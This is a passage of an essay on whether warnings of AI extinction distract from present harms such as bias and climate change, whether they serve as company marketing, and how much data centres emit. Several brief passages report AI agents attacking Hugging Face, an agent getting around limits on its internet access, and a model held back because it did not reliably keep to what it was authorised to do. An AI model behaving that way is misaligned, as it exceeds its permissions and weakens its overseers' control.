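The best direct test is three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific, with samples balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part in more than one experiment. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

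Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

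The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the results. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses in all, and some would look true by chance. A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the result.

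| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after doom headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes go against the critics' claim, although only one is clearly more than chance. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This fall deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. But the third study was larger, and given its results, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, so the drop in the second study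 was probably a fluke, or at least an overestimate.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Either they weren't really picturing human extinction, or a ten-point scale can't show how much worse extinction is than losing a job.

The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines once, in a survey, which is unlike following the news for three years. They could also give every harm a high score, so they didn't have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the answers, so we can't tell from it whether doom headlines make people care less about climate change, as Richards and colleagues feared.

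In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes cautiously said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A blog post in response, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and called the distraction claim untrue. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments tested only how a few headlines affect individual readers. The researchers do seem unlikely to have wanted this result, since Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing it on social media.

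### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely for non-survey evidence on Erich Grunewald, who in late 2023 looked for signs that the year's extinction warnings had hurt work on present harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter (now X) followers and grants, and compared the dispute with environmental politics.

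Searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. Grunewald also estimated that, after allowing for interest in AI generally, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. By his estimates, the same rise reduced searches for copyright by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. He couldn't distinguish most of the other effects from zero. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, all suddenly gained Twitter followers around the time of the warnings or just after.

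Grants also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Hanna's institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, raising the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but gave no timeframe.

AI ethics did not collapse in 2023, but this evidence doesn't show whether the extinction warnings affected it. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything related to AI, so AI ethics could have grown, but less than it would have without the warnings. Grunewald assumes in his estimate that no hidden factor raised or lowered several kinds of search together, and he admits that this assumption is false. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of the money he counted may have been approved before the warnings. His data also end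 in 2023, too early to show a slow shift of money or talent.

He found one sign that existential risk was crowding out other concerns. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that other international and national processes were better places to address present harms. That is a reasonable defence, but only if ministers give those processes similar attention.

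### Newsrooms, budgets and parliaments

Extinction talk could lead institutions to neglect present harms even if no member of the public worried any less about them. A person can tell a pollster that she is very worried about ten problems at once, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and parliaments have limited time for debate.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research review posted in September 2026, Freire, Nahon and colleagues concluded that the distraction question "remains contested". They thought Hoes and Gilardi's result counted against a simple version of the claim that talk of AI extinction distracts individuals, but left open how such talk affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On the other side, they cited Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave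 a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks, disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe. Its warning shows that Parliament was not completely distracted, but also suggests that committee members saw some danger of distraction.

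Spending on climate, AI safety and AI ethics is hard to compare because there is no agreed total for either AI field. The two overlap, and companies do much of their safety research in-house without publishing what it costs. Foundations and private donors give roughly $10 billion a year to climate work, and governments and investors spend far more. Headcounts give a rough idea of the AI fields' size. Jacobin reported a September 2022 estimate of about 400 full-time AI safety researchers, and fewer than 900 people attended the main AI ethics conference in 2023. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022. A field of 400 people can't have taken much from climate science. It could have taken something from AI ethics, which is about as small and appeals to some of the same donors, so better spending figures would be most useful for comparing those two fields.

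Concern about extinction does not appear to have pushed aside experts' other concerns about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. These leading risks included both present and future dangers. The short time limit may have discouraged some experts from choosing risks they expect later.

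### A finite pool of worry?

Climate researchers were arguing about distraction well before ChatGPT. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when another threat looms. The 2008 recession seemed to support this, because people who became anxious about money also became more inclined to doubt that climate change was real or serious. COVID-19 later tested the idea on a larger scale than any experiment could.

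In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate change material fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then fell again.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that worry about climate change had hardly changed. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the answers didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans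 were causing it. Three months into lockdown, 55% said that climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse.

Yet over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Tweets mentioning "covid" were more than 20 times as common. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people since 2008. They admit that the school strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have offset some of the virus's effect.

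*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry less about it. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

Some news reports blurred the difference between worry and attention. The political scientist Oleg Smirnov compared tweets about climate change from 2020 and 2021 with those from 2019. TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above* reported his study as showing that COVID-19 had reduced concern about the climate, and WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) explained his findings by the finite pool of worry. But someone who stops tweeting about a problem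 may be just as worried about it as before. A larger study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, tried to address this by analysing the emotions in nearly 24 million tweets, and noted that surveys so far seemed to support the finite pool of attention.

War might be a harder test of the theory that people have a finite pool of worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites work in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence on the theory mixed. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, studied Ukrainians living through the Russian invasion, and Re.Climate's *Finding Hope in a Time of Crisis* describes their results as a challenge to the theory.

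If the COVID pandemic barely reduced concern about the climate, headlines about AI are unlikely to reduce it much. They could still draw attention away from climate change, and that can do damage even if people stay just as worried, because editors and politicians also respond to what people are talking about. The COVID studies therefore support a modest version of the distraction argument. Nobody knows how much attention AI extinction takes from climate change, and it has never dominated the news as the virus did.

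Concern about climate change has weakened lately in some surveys, while AI was constantly in the news. An Ipsos poll of 40,000 people in 50 countries, reported in Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips*, found that 52% put war among their top three concerns and 31% put climate change there. In the countries the poll had also covered in 2022, the gap between climate change and the leading concern had grown from 12 points to 16. Because respondents could choose only three concerns, some of that change could reflect new fears rather than less worry about climate change.

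But Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities* reports a different survey, by GlobeScan, in which concern fell between 2024 and 2025 in every Asian country except Japan. The suggested explanations were the war in Gaza, inequality and the cost of living. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change*, which introduces the company's 2026 report, also cites the cost of living and conflict as forces changing public attitudes. War and the cost of living are therefore the first places to look for what has displaced concern about climate change.

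### Warming and dirty air

People who fear AI extinction often answer the critics by asking whether concern about long-term warming distracts from today's air pollution and oil spills. Few campaigners complain that climate change gets too much attention, though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths worldwide and someone who cared only about present harm could make that complaint.

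One reason is that the two problems have a common cause, so burning less coal both slows warming and clears the air. Rich countries mostly dealt with their worst air pollution before they took up climate change, and poor countries, where the air is often still terrible, still pay attention to it. But concern about future warming has sometimes made present air pollution worse. European governments encouraged people to buy diesel cars partly because they emit less carbon dioxide, and people in cities breathed more nitrogen dioxide as a result.

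The analogy helps to the extent that AI's present and future dangers also have common causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that they do, because today's systems can worsen other existential risks without becoming superintelligent. A society that can't agree on basic facts would presumably be worse at handling a pandemic or an arms race. Some remedies also overlap, since an outside auditor can check a model for both bias and signs of deception. The argument is plausible, but the paper proposes mechanisms without measuring them.

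A more important difference is that nearly everyone who campaigns against air pollution accepts that long-term warming is real, while many critics of AI extinction warnings don't accept that the danger is real and so see no reason to divert any attention to it. The analogy can show that attention to one problem need not harm work on another, but it can't persuade someone who thinks one of the problems is imaginary.

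Another common reply is that the critics' logic would apply to any problem. Climate change would distract from obesity, obesity would distract from threats to democracy, and nobody could ever raise a new problem. This reply works against the general point that attention is limited, but not against a specific complaint, such as one about three of the four round tables at a summit.

Calling something a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everybody within 50 years, it deserves a great deal of attention, even if other urgent causes get less, but if the chance is one in a billion, any attention from a minister is wasted. Grunewald therefore came to think that the question of distraction was unimportant, and that both sides should argue about how large the risks are. He is mostly right, though people have to divide up budgets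 before that argument ends, and it helps to know what they give up by doing so.

### Does doom discourage people?

Climate scientists also disagree among themselves about frightening the public. Michael Mann, one of the best known, has long argued that telling people it is too late to prevent catastrophe can do as much harm as denying climate change, because people who believe it give up. He and others call this attitude "doomism".

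Mann's complaint is about despair over a problem, whereas the distraction argument is about neglect of other problems. His complaint applies mainly to people who present disaster as certain. The CAIS signatories called for work to reduce the risk, which would be pointless if they thought nothing could be done. A reader who comes away from a book or podcast convinced that everyone will be dead in ten years is a better example of what Mann fears.

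Some evidence suggests that extinction warnings move people less than either the people who issue them or their critics suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that campaigns about AI existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, extinction talk is a poor way to mobilise the public, but it is also unlikely to have drawn many people away from other causes.

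The British climate survey found something similar. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about the Australian wildfires, melting glaciers, floods at home and the climate protests. None of the answers correlated significantly with any change in how serious people thought climate change was. Climate news had no more visible effect on their beliefs than the pandemic did. Mann may still be right about the smaller number of people who already care enough to act. They are the ones who could give up, and a survey of the general public would easily miss them.

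## Are extinction warnings a form of marketing?

Many people who call AI extinction a distraction also think the warnings benefit AI companies. Bender told Vice in 2023 that the CAIS statement distracted people from present harms and made the signatories' technology look far more powerful than it is.

The charge that extinction warnings are marketing returned in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such predictions impress investors and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Marx is a fairly clear recent example of the climate-only position.

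### Four accusations

People who call the warnings marketing may mean any of four things, and each leads to different predictions.

| Version | The claim | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies warn of extinction to make their products look powerful | Warnings grow louder around launches and share sales, and stop when they cost money |
| Steering | Companies want regulators to think about future systems | Companies welcome rules for future systems and resist rules for what they sell now |
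| Exclusion | Companies want rules that only large firms can afford | The largest companies ask for strict, binding rules, and their smaller rivals object |
| Sincere but convenient | Company leaders believe the warnings, and the belief suits them | Warnings are older than the products and continue when they are costly, but the leaders favour remedies that let them keep building |

Critics often accuse companies both of trying to escape regulation, which would mean asking for weak rules, and of trying to burden their rivals, which would mean asking for strict ones. The same company could want different things from different laws. But if any lobbying counts as confirming one accusation or the other, neither has been tested, so critics need evidence about particular rules.

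### Does doom sell?

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the simplest case that extinction warnings work as advertising. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. He allows that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

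Companies have gained publicity before by warning that their products are dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model anyway, and according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building.

Companies also publish "system cards", which describe how they trained a model and how it failed. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that they do this voluntarily, and that OpenAI's system card included an alarming story about GPT-4 without mentioning the people who had prompted the model and intervened. The omission is good evidence of exaggeration, because those details would have made the story less impressive.

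Rivals make the accusation too. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding flaws in software, saying it was too powerful for wider release. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, but OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own.

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in autumn 2026 looks like a clear example of an extinction warning serving as marketing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company told investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

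But the filing is weak evidence that warnings of doom attract investors. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, told CBS News that long lists of them are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list was still unusually long, at 93 pages to SpaceX's 38 (Mint, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Investors also had a simpler reason to buy, which was that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

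According to Mint, Anthropic's founders present the company's share sale in their letter to shareholders as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, which turns the danger into a reason to invest. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour criticises the argument behind this, which is that the risk justifies building the technology because worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. He doesn't doubt that the employees who issue warnings mean them. He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on the hype around a technology and adds to it.

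Anthropic also needs a great deal of money. It has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It therefore needs investors to expect much more powerful models. Cade Diehm of the World Ethical Data Foundation argues in Raconteur that fear keeps money coming in while runaway costs and concentrated power go unchallenged. The incentive to exaggerate is real, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

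Some of the best evidence against the advertising version comes from Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials. He found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with products that organise book clubs and help write eulogies. AI companies apparently don't choose extinction as a theme when they pay for advertising. Serazio could reply that commercials are for consumers and the warnings are for investors, but a company can't choose who hears a warning. In a March 2026 NBC poll cited by Fast Company, 57% of respondents said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and a company that has published its fears will find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the danger.

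The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". He says in *Dear AI Companies* that firms could build and promote useful, even revolutionary, products without any talk of existential harm. That may well be true, but it makes the warnings harder to explain as advertising. Advertising explains a theatrical product launch much better than it explains telling the public that everyone might die, because a company can look powerful by promising to cure diseases without making anyone want to ban it.

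### Which rules do the companies want?

The week before the CAIS statement, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the proposed AI Act. Vice reported that he was worried about rules that would require companies to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. He then signed the CAIS statement, which called for action on extinction risk. The steering version predicts this, since the European rules would have applied to products already on sale. Bender told Vice it was "no wonder" that companies would want to reframe the discussion when regulators were not falling for the hype. Still, a company can object to parts of one law and want other laws, and a single threat is weak evidence of a strategy.

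In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such announcements as a way "to manufacture public trust". That is too cynical to be useful as a general rule, because it could be used to dismiss any statement a company made. A fairer complaint is that supporting the option to pause requires no sacrifice from a company until someone proposes to use it.

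Some people who reject extinction risk support the exclusion version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", and other sceptics worry that rules inspired by doomsday scenarios could favour large companies over smaller competitors.

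LeCun's dismissal of extinction risk also counts against the idea that the whole industry gains from alarm. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, and Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's head of global affairs, have dismissed the risk too. If warning of extinction were such good advertising, Meta's leaders would have had as much reason to do it as OpenAI's. Dismissing the danger can itself be profitable. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* notes that the investor Peter Thiel, who warned early that fear could lead to overregulation, has invested in several AI companies.

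Meta's position seemed to shift in November 2026, when its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to put safety first, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A critic could attribute the shift to a change in Meta's interests, while someone worried about AI could attribute it to new evidence.

### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

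The worry is much older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, who had no AI product to promote, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in WBUR's *Ask the ethicist*, 2025).

In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over a decade ago with people who expected AI to wipe out humanity. AI was then "basically an abstract notion" to most of the public. His account is useful evidence that people were giving these warnings before they had much to sell, because he didn't believe the warnings himself.

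The founders of the leading companies were worried early too. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Hassabis and Shane Legg, DeepMind's scientific founders, met at a lecture on safety. In 2015 Musk and Altman planned OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. New Humanist adds that in 2015, years before ChatGPT, Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

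This history suggests that founders responded to fears about AI in ways that suited them, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the danger to sell software. Mallaby calls the rivalry over DeepMind "a competitive safety thing", and each new founder concluded that he should respond to the danger of AI by building it himself. In 2016 Musk accused DeepMind of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", yet he now says his own company can be trusted with superintelligence.

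Many CAIS signatories, including Bengio and climate specialists such as Robock, had no AI company to promote, though academics can gain grants and fame from a frightening subject. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* takes a cynical view of Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose alarms kept their names in the news, but concedes that "they might actually believe it, too".

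### What did the companies give up in 2026?

Actions that cost a company money are a better test of whether it believes its warnings than its statements are. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

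OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

By 2026 OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers, and it presumably lost sales by keeping its newest model off the market, which we wouldn't expect if the warning were advertising. A cynic could compare this to GPT-2 and call it a boast that the model is too dangerous to sell, but OpenAI had no products to sell in 2019.

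The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, because companies also pause over smaller risks. Airlines, for example, ground their planes after a crash. The prospect of lawsuits and angry customers after the July attack was reason enough for OpenAI to stop.

Altman's decision to keep OpenAI off the stock market in 2026 was probably a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him explaining that the company had work to do on safety. But OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility.

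Coxon gave up more relative to what he had. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his equity vested, about two months before the company's record share sale. In his resignation post, he insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. His warning, at least, is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is a mixed case. He wrote that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as The Indian Express's *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) reports, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. A general slowdown also does the least harm to a company near the front, because it keeps its lead. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of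 employees, and Altman promised to match it. This promise is more substantial, because the evaluators could discover things that either company would rather hide.

On the day of the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary on safety and would not bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal reports that the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so other shareholders can't force them to hurry or to slow down.

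On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". That counts against the claim that extinction warnings are meant to keep out small competitors, because an unenforceable promise doesn't exclude anyone. The accord does fit the critics' older complaint that AI companies want to regulate themselves. But Trump had already chosen voluntary arrangements over a strict mandate, so the companies may have signed the strongest agreement on offer. The accord will be better evidence of their sincerity if an auditor objects to a product and the company delays it.

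The view that the warnings are sincere but also convenient for the companies explains most of the evidence. The warnings are older than the products, and a flagship model was kept off the market, yet executives keep concluding that their own company should carry on. Other versions of the marketing charge probably explain particular episodes, such as Altman's threat to leave Europe. The weakest version is that extinction is simply an advertising slogan.

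### When does a motive matter?

A speaker's motive matters when people have to take the speaker's word for something. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that advanced AI is dangerous, and thinks a company would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger were real and 30% if it weren't. A warning should then raise the belief to

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If a company would profit so much from a warning that it would issue one with 90% probability whether or not the danger was real, the warning should leave that belief at 10%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning is a reason to lower the estimate only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger.

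If critics proved that Altman and Amodei were only selling something, the two men's testimony would no longer count as evidence. That proof would not affect the argument from goals and power, or METR's findings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Critics who go from "this helps their share price" to "this isn't true" have not shown that the warnings are false.

The same reasoning helps defend climate science. Fossil-fuel companies gained from doubt about warming, and Exxon publicly stressed the uncertainty while its own scientists were forecasting warming quite accurately. But other businesses can gain from alarm. Insurers can charge more for flood cover when people fear floods, and solar companies can benefit when frightened governments subsidise their panels. People who deny climate change have long said that scientists exaggerate to win grants, and the right response is to point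 to the temperature measurements.

Musk has had a financial interest in alarm about both AI and climate change. Seymour cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on how early OpenAI investors such as Musk argued that climate change was bad but wouldn't kill everyone, whereas AI could. Musk also runs Tesla, which sells more electric cars when people worry about carbon dioxide, but Tesla's profits are no reason to doubt global warming.

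Climate warnings are easier to check than AI warnings, though, and this difference favours the critics. Anyone can check temperature records without trusting an insurer or a solar company, whereas AI companies own the systems they warn about and control much of the evidence. Quanta Magazine's complaint about the GPT-4 card shows what can go wrong, and even METR's investigators relied on OpenAI for access. It is therefore reasonable to be more suspicious of an AI company's account of its own model than of a published temperature series. The remedy is outside access to the models, which would also help show whether the warnings are exaggerated.

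### An objection from the left

Some critics think exposing hype is the wrong way to fight the AI industry. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, or "a lie of exaggeration". They include the claim that AI doom is advertising among the criticisms that focus too much on such lies. They accept that there is plenty of hype and admire many of the people who attack it, but they argue that eliminating it would solve hardly any of the problems.

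One of their examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to search for speech by foreigners that conflicts with American foreign policy and to cancel their visas. The software will make mistakes, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, the mistakes help, because everyone has to fear being next. Neither better software nor more honest advertising would solve this problem.

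Their other main example is work. Bender and Hanna call claims that AI will replace workers a form of advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree, but point out that the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, and that workers hear the same claims as a threat. Employers can use that threat to hold down wages even if the tool does the job badly, just as cheap furniture drove out better furniture without matching its quality.

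This is a strong argument about present harms, and it explains why some critics are impatient with the dispute over marketing. But it slightly understates the value of exposing lies. A union that can show the machine doesn't work has a better bargaining position, and investors who stop believing the promises may stop paying for the data centres. Blix and Glimmer don't fear rogue AI, and they regard talk of scheming models as misinformation. But their main point applies to extinction warnings too, because showing that a company benefits from describing its system as dangerous doesn't make the system safe. It also applies to climate change, since a data centre built on exaggerated promises still uses electricity.

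## How do AI's energy use and emissions bear on the argument?

Companies train and run AI in data centres, which get much of their electricity from coal and gas. AI therefore contributes to the danger that climate-concerned critics fear most. They can also point to this harm without predicting what future AI will do.

The strength of the argument depends on whether AI's emissions are large enough that building more of it makes a climate catastrophe noticeably more likely. Small emissions would still do harm, but they would be a weak reason to rank AI's effect on the climate above its other dangers.

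### How much do data centres emit?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, makes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Their use rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, in line with the agency's projections, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026).

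The IEA has projected data centres' 2030 electricity demand at least three times. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported the first projection, and Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) and Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reported the latest.

| Date of projection | Electricity in 2030 | Emissions |
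|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 945 TWh | 1% of world emissions from burning fuel by 2030, up from 0.5% |
| April 2026 | 950 TWh | About 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from electricity |
| November 2026 | 1,000 TWh | 70% higher by 2030 |

The 0.5% in the top row comes from the IEA's *AI and climate change*, which attributes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to data centres' electricity, out of a total of 35,000 million. The 180 million excludes emissions from the data centres' backup generators. If AI grows faster than expected, the share could be 1.4% in 2030.

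These figures also cover email, banking and films, and there is no clean total for AI, but the IEA's numbers allow a rough guess. If data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030, and those built for AI account for three-quarters of the increase, AI data centres will add about 385 TWh. In April the agency expected their use to triple by 2030, which would make the increase twice what they used in 2025. They would therefore have used about 190 TWh in 2025, or 40% of the total for all data centres. This estimate combines two reports and could easily be off by a quarter, but it suggests that AI causes roughly 0.2% of the world's emissions from burning fuel.

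The world's data centres would add very little warming. At 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, together they would warm the world by less than 0.002 °C in a decade, based on the IPCC's best estimate of about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes.

However, one could excuse almost any industry with the same calculation. Aviation, for example, produces only about 2.5% of the carbon dioxide from energy. Warming comes from many small contributions, and nearly all of them have to shrink. The IEA expects emissions to rise up to 2030 in only a few sectors, including data centres, road transport and aviation.

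AI might also reduce emissions elsewhere, for instance by finding methane leaks or running heating systems more efficiently, but these savings are hypothetical, while AI is already producing emissions. The IEA estimates that existing uses could save 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if companies adopted them widely, four times what data centres would emit in its central case. But it adds that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that extra travel in driverless cars could cancel the savings.

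### Do the footprint claims meet the critics' own standard?

The critics object that extinction warnings rely on imagined systems, unreliable numbers and claims from interested parties. The best research on AI's environmental footprint, including some of Luccioni's, is much less open to these objections.

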